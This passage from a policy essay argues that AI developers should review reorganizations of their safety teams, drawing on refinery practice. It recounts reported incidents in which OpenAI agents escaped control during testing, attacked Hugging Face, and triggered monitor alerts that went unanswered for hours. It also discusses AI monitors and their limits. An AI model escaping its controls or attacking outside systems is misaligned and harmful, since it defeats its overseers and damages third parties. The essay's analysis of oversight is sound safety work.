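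There is less evidence about workload. David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, resigned in the fall and published an essay in The Atlantic. According to long extracts in a Chinese article, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, Robinson wrote that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes. Robinson also described a second failure, which happened after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. The monitoring system raised an alert, but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule already applied to that run, the response was two hours late.

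The July merger may have harmed the incident response more than the original tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, Wired described a messy reorganization of the teams that oversee alignment (making models do what people intend) for OpenAI's most powerful models, just as the escapes came to light. Some of these staff may have had to adjust to new managers while dealing with the incident, the kind of distraction HSE warns about.

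### Dismissals and resignations

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

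The two sides disagree about the reasons. OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Korbak says a manager told him, without giving details, that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they followed the norms of the time, and that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI has not published specifics, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

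Even when a company has good reason to dismiss someone, it may still need to find out what work that person was doing. Korbak says that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building after the meeting, which left little chance for a handover. If Korbak was the only person who knew what METR had asked for and what OpenAI had agreed to, he was what the Energy Institute calls a singleton. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on X that it remains committed to outside evaluators, but someone has to do the daily work this requires.

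Korbak and colleagues also fear that their former coworkers will stop raising concerns. An OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for doing so. Even if that is true, staff who cannot tell what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The letter requests written rules on working with evaluators, which would help whichever side is telling the truth.

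Robinson's resignation is a simpler case, a single departure of the kind the CCPS counts as a personnel change. Robinson had led the drafting of the framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 releases of frontier models. The text of the framework remains, but if people later dispute what a clause was meant to require, Robinson will no longer be at the company to explain it. Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). According to the essay, in three and a half years at the company Robinson knew of no colleague with practical experience of flying aircraft safely or keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down.

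OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company's executive departures are not unusual and only attract more attention, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. A source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders before the company sells shares to the public. That could well be true of a revenue chief, but turnover in safety roles is more relevant to safety. OpenAI has had three heads of safety systems since the start of 2024, and three people led Preparedness in less than three years. Nobody has published comparable figures for other developers, so it is hard to say whether this turnover is high for the industry.

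Outsiders know much less about changes elsewhere. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter about how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not give a specific reason. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within 24 hours of each other the same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These reports establish that people left, but a task map would also need to show who took over their work. Sharma's departure may have made little difference to safety if Anthropic had a trained successor ready; otherwise, the research could have stalled without any announcement of a team closure.

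### Work handed to AI systems

AI developers are handing coding, review and research to their own models, which may be the biggest change in who does what at these companies, even if nobody leaves. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Citing a securities filing, Infobae reported in October that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the code added at Anthropic in September, and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

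An engineer who is responsible for 45 times as much code as in 2024, most of it written by a model, has a different job, even though lines of code are a poor measure of responsibility. The CCPS would class this as a change in task allocation. California requires a refinery to assess a change that increases employees' responsibilities by 15 percent.

OpenAI is also handing safety work to AI. It now requires AI to monitor all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it uses models to probe its own defenses. It eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. The new controls add about 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Forlini.

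The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this. On June 27 a tool raised the alarm, and people decided to let the test continue. The CCPS also ranks automatic shutdown above procedures that depend on people. But a high-level switch on a tank measures one thing and engineers can test it, whereas an AI monitor has to interpret another model's reasoning, which does not always reflect what that model is doing. Korbak and colleagues warn that newer models are becoming harder to monitor in this way.

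HSE's advice that a company should remain an "intelligent customer" of its contractors also applies when AI developers delegate work to models. Engineers who rarely write code or run experiments themselves may lose the competence to judge a model's work, and there might be no sign of a problem for years, as at Longford.

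## What a change review would require at an AI developer

Outside officials have examined at least one major organizational change at an AI developer before it took effect. In October 2025 OpenAI, whose parent is a nonprofit, converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's review took just over a year. The state hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which names no safety specialist. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the concessions California won: protecting charitable assets, prioritizing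 safety and keeping OpenAI in the state.

The reviews changed the plan. OpenAI's first proposal would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects with no control over the company. Under the final terms, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics including a former OpenAI employee, calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the proposal, though weaker than the nonprofit's previous direct control over management.

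### What the attorneys general covered

On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI also promised the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.

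These terms protect independent challenge, which BP weakened when it dismantled Amoco's central safety group. But they leave out most of what a MOOC review would cover. The two departments' documents specify who has authority at the top, but not who tests the models, whether those people have enough time, or how OpenAI would keep its tests going during the transition.

They also say little about staff for the committee. *Not For Private Gain* questions whether part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees, and calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, says the memorandum already requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. But the memorandum only requires the company to supply whatever people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles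 any disagreement about what those are. The board can therefore get staff for the committee, but it is not required to ask for them.

OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and it must notify Delaware in advance of significant changes in corporate governance.

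OpenAI divided the Preparedness team's work in 2026, a change that fits none of California's categories. California is therefore entitled to notice if OpenAI moves its head office to Texas, but probably not if it closes the team that assesses catastrophic risks. Delaware's wording is broader, but a company could reasonably read it as covering only boards and voting rights. California's officials have quarterly meetings with senior company staff, where they could ask about such changes. The committee oversees the company's safety processes, so it could also have reviewed the split under its existing powers, but whether it did is not publicly known.

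In November 2026 California sued both the company and the nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a committee with strong powers was not enough to make people several levels below it follow procedures.

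No comparable review seems to have preceded the merger of Elon Musk's companies xAI and SpaceX, and neither company appears to have published a safety assessment of it. SpaceX announced the purchase on February 2, 2026, partly to build data centers in space, according to *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026). *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. In July xAI became SpaceXAI, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In a MOOC review, the reviewers would have asked whose safety standards the combined company would use and who could delay a model's release. OpenAI faced outside scrutiny because its parent is a charity, which is unrelated to how dangerous OpenAI's or xAI's models are.

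### What current rules require

Most rules for AI developers require them to have a safety function. Few say anything about assessing a change to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and how it decides when to update the document. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change to it, publish the new version with a justification. Under this law, a reorganization therefore matters only if it leads the developer to break or rewrite its framework, and the developer can explain the change publicly afterwards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, similarly relies on published frameworks and reports of serious incidents.

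SB 53 could still support MOOC, because it makes a developer's promises enforceable. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A developer that promised in its framework to review reorganizations would have a legal duty to do so, but it could later delete the promise and publish its reasons.

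The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to MOOC. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign clear responsibility for managing severe risks, and to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also agree to reassess their framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to believe that something has undermined or will undermine it. A plan to close a risk team could require an early reassessment, but the developer decides whether it does. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026.

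In the United States, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, which Duball describes as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Beyond creating the teams, these standards could also require companies to assess any later decision to split or shrink them.

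### Audits that lapse when a company changes

An auditor could supply the missing check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, including how clearly each company assigns responsibility. (Miles Brundage is the adviser who left OpenAI in 2024.) A major training run, a release, a serious incident or an unusual new integration would trigger an extra review. Each certificate would state the assumptions behind it, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if a material change made them false.

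Reorganizations are not on that list, but they could still count as material changes. Brundage and colleagues point to a precedent in aviation, where a company must apply to amend its approval if an organizational change means it no longer meets the requirements. An auditor could write into a certificate that one named person compares the evidence on all catastrophic risks. Splitting the team would then invalidate the certificate unless someone else took over that task. But Brundage and colleagues also say there is no consensus on which changes are material.

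Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance only once or twice a year because they expect it to change slowly. But OpenAI merged its safety and research teams and divided the Preparedness work within about a month, so an audit finished in June 2026 would have described reporting lines that no longer existed in August. Adding reorganizations of safety teams to the list of triggering events would fix this. Cost is another obstacle. Auditors would review major decisions as they happen only at the third of four proposed levels of assurance, which could cost several million dollars a year and which Brundage and colleagues thought might be feasible in early 2027.

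Nobody appears to have proposed MOOC itself for AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference from the chemical and nuclear industries. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. It recommends that safety staff report to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, and that companies answer safety objections in writing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recommends senior safety posts and traceable processes. These proposals concern how a company should be organized, whereas MOOC adds a check each time the organization changes.

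### An illustration: splitting a risk team

In an invented case, a developer has a central team of 12 people who evaluate its models for catastrophic risks. It wants to replace the team with three groups of four, for cybersecurity, biology and self-improving AI, and to put each group in the research department that works on its subject. Reviewers interview the team and map six tasks.

| Task | Owner now | Proposed owner | What the reviewers find |
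|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Whole team | Each group | The two engineers who maintain the shared test software would both join the cybersecurity group |
| Judging whether a model crosses a risk threshold | Head of team | Three group leaders | The leaders may apply different standards of proof |
| Combining evidence across risks | Head of team, informally | Nobody | The task is in no job description, so the plan omits it |
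| Stopping a release | Head of team | Head of research | The new owner is also responsible for launching on time |
| Answering alerts | 12 people in rotation | Four people in each group | Each person would be on call 13 weeks a year instead of about four |
| Keeping records of decisions | Team's program manager | Each group | Nobody would keep a complete record for a model |

The reviewers then test a scenario. At 3 p.m. on a Thursday, 18 hours before a launch, the cybersecurity group finds that the model can take over the software that runs automated laboratories. The biology group has already cleared the model, partly because it could not carry out laboratory work. The two findings together might cross a threshold that neither crosses alone. Repeating the biology tests takes 12 hours, interpreting them takes three and deciding what to do takes one:

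12 + 3 + 1 = 16 hours

That leaves two hours to spare if someone sees the connection immediately, but the plan doesn't require anyone to read both groups' results. If the biology leader hears about the finding at 8 p.m., only 13 hours remain, and the launch goes ahead before the answer arrives.

The reviewers recommend the split on several conditions. The company must first appoint one person to read all the results, with a trained deputy, and let that person postpone a launch without the head of research's consent. Any open question that involves two groups must automatically delay a launch. The three groups share one on-call rotation until each has enough trained people, and one of the software engineers trains a replacement in another group. The program manager keeps the central record.

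Before the central team closes, it and the new groups separately evaluate the same model and compare their judgments. The new groups also rehearse the Thursday scenario without help from the central team's head. Managers record how long the central team takes to answer an alert and how many evaluations are overdue, then check both figures after three months and after a year. They agree in advance how much worse the figures can get before they restore the central team.

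### Where the comparison with a refinery is weaker

Tasks at an AI developer are often harder to write down than tasks at a refinery. A refinery procedure can specify which valve to open, but a researcher deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon has to use judgment, often with methods less than a year old. Task mapping can show that somebody makes this judgment but not whether they make it well, so the old and new evaluators in the illustration assess the same model. Other tasks are easier to define, such as following up on warnings, which nobody was clearly responsible for before the Hugging Face break-in.

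AI developers also reorganize so often that a full review each time would slow them badly. With a register of safety-critical tasks, like the one HSE suggests, a developer could review only the changes that affect who does those tasks. If it reorganizes too fast to keep the register current, it won't know who is responsible for safety.

Some changes, such as resignations, are outside the company's control, and an expert may leave for a rival with little warning. But the company can decide what work continues while the post is empty. It could list the posts that someone qualified must fill before certain tests or training runs go ahead, much as a plant needs a minimum crew. A single resignation could then halt valuable work, which would give executives a good reason to train deputies.

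Defining the boundary of the hazardous process is harder. OSHA's PSM standard applies to processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain chemicals, so a company can tell which parts of a site the standard covers. SB 53 identifies the largest developers by computing power and revenue, but those measures do not show which of their activities are dangerous. A model can be dangerous before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a company's best-known product can miss a riskier internal model, so they prefer to examine the whole company. For MOOC, that boundary would be too wide, because almost any staffing change would fall inside it. A developer could start with the tasks its safety framework depends on, then add monitoring of training and testing, and protection of its model files. Any such list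 will be partly guesswork until there is more experience of accidents and near misses.

Finally, the reviewers may answer to the executives who want the change, which is also a problem at refineries. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial remedy, but nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Robert Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calls the nonprofit's control "illusory". Under the White House Accord, the companies will hire their own outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries, and suggest that insurers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead.

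Even independent reviewers might achieve little. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster, because its people gradually come to treat warnings as normal. Kroll and colleagues criticize companies for adopting audits and documentation without showing that they improve safety. The same criticism applies to MOOC, given how BP treated its reviewers' recommendations at Texas City. If reviewers reported in writing that nobody would combine the evidence on different risks, executives could still refuse to appoint someone, but the safety committee, an auditor or a court would have proof that the executives knew about the gap.
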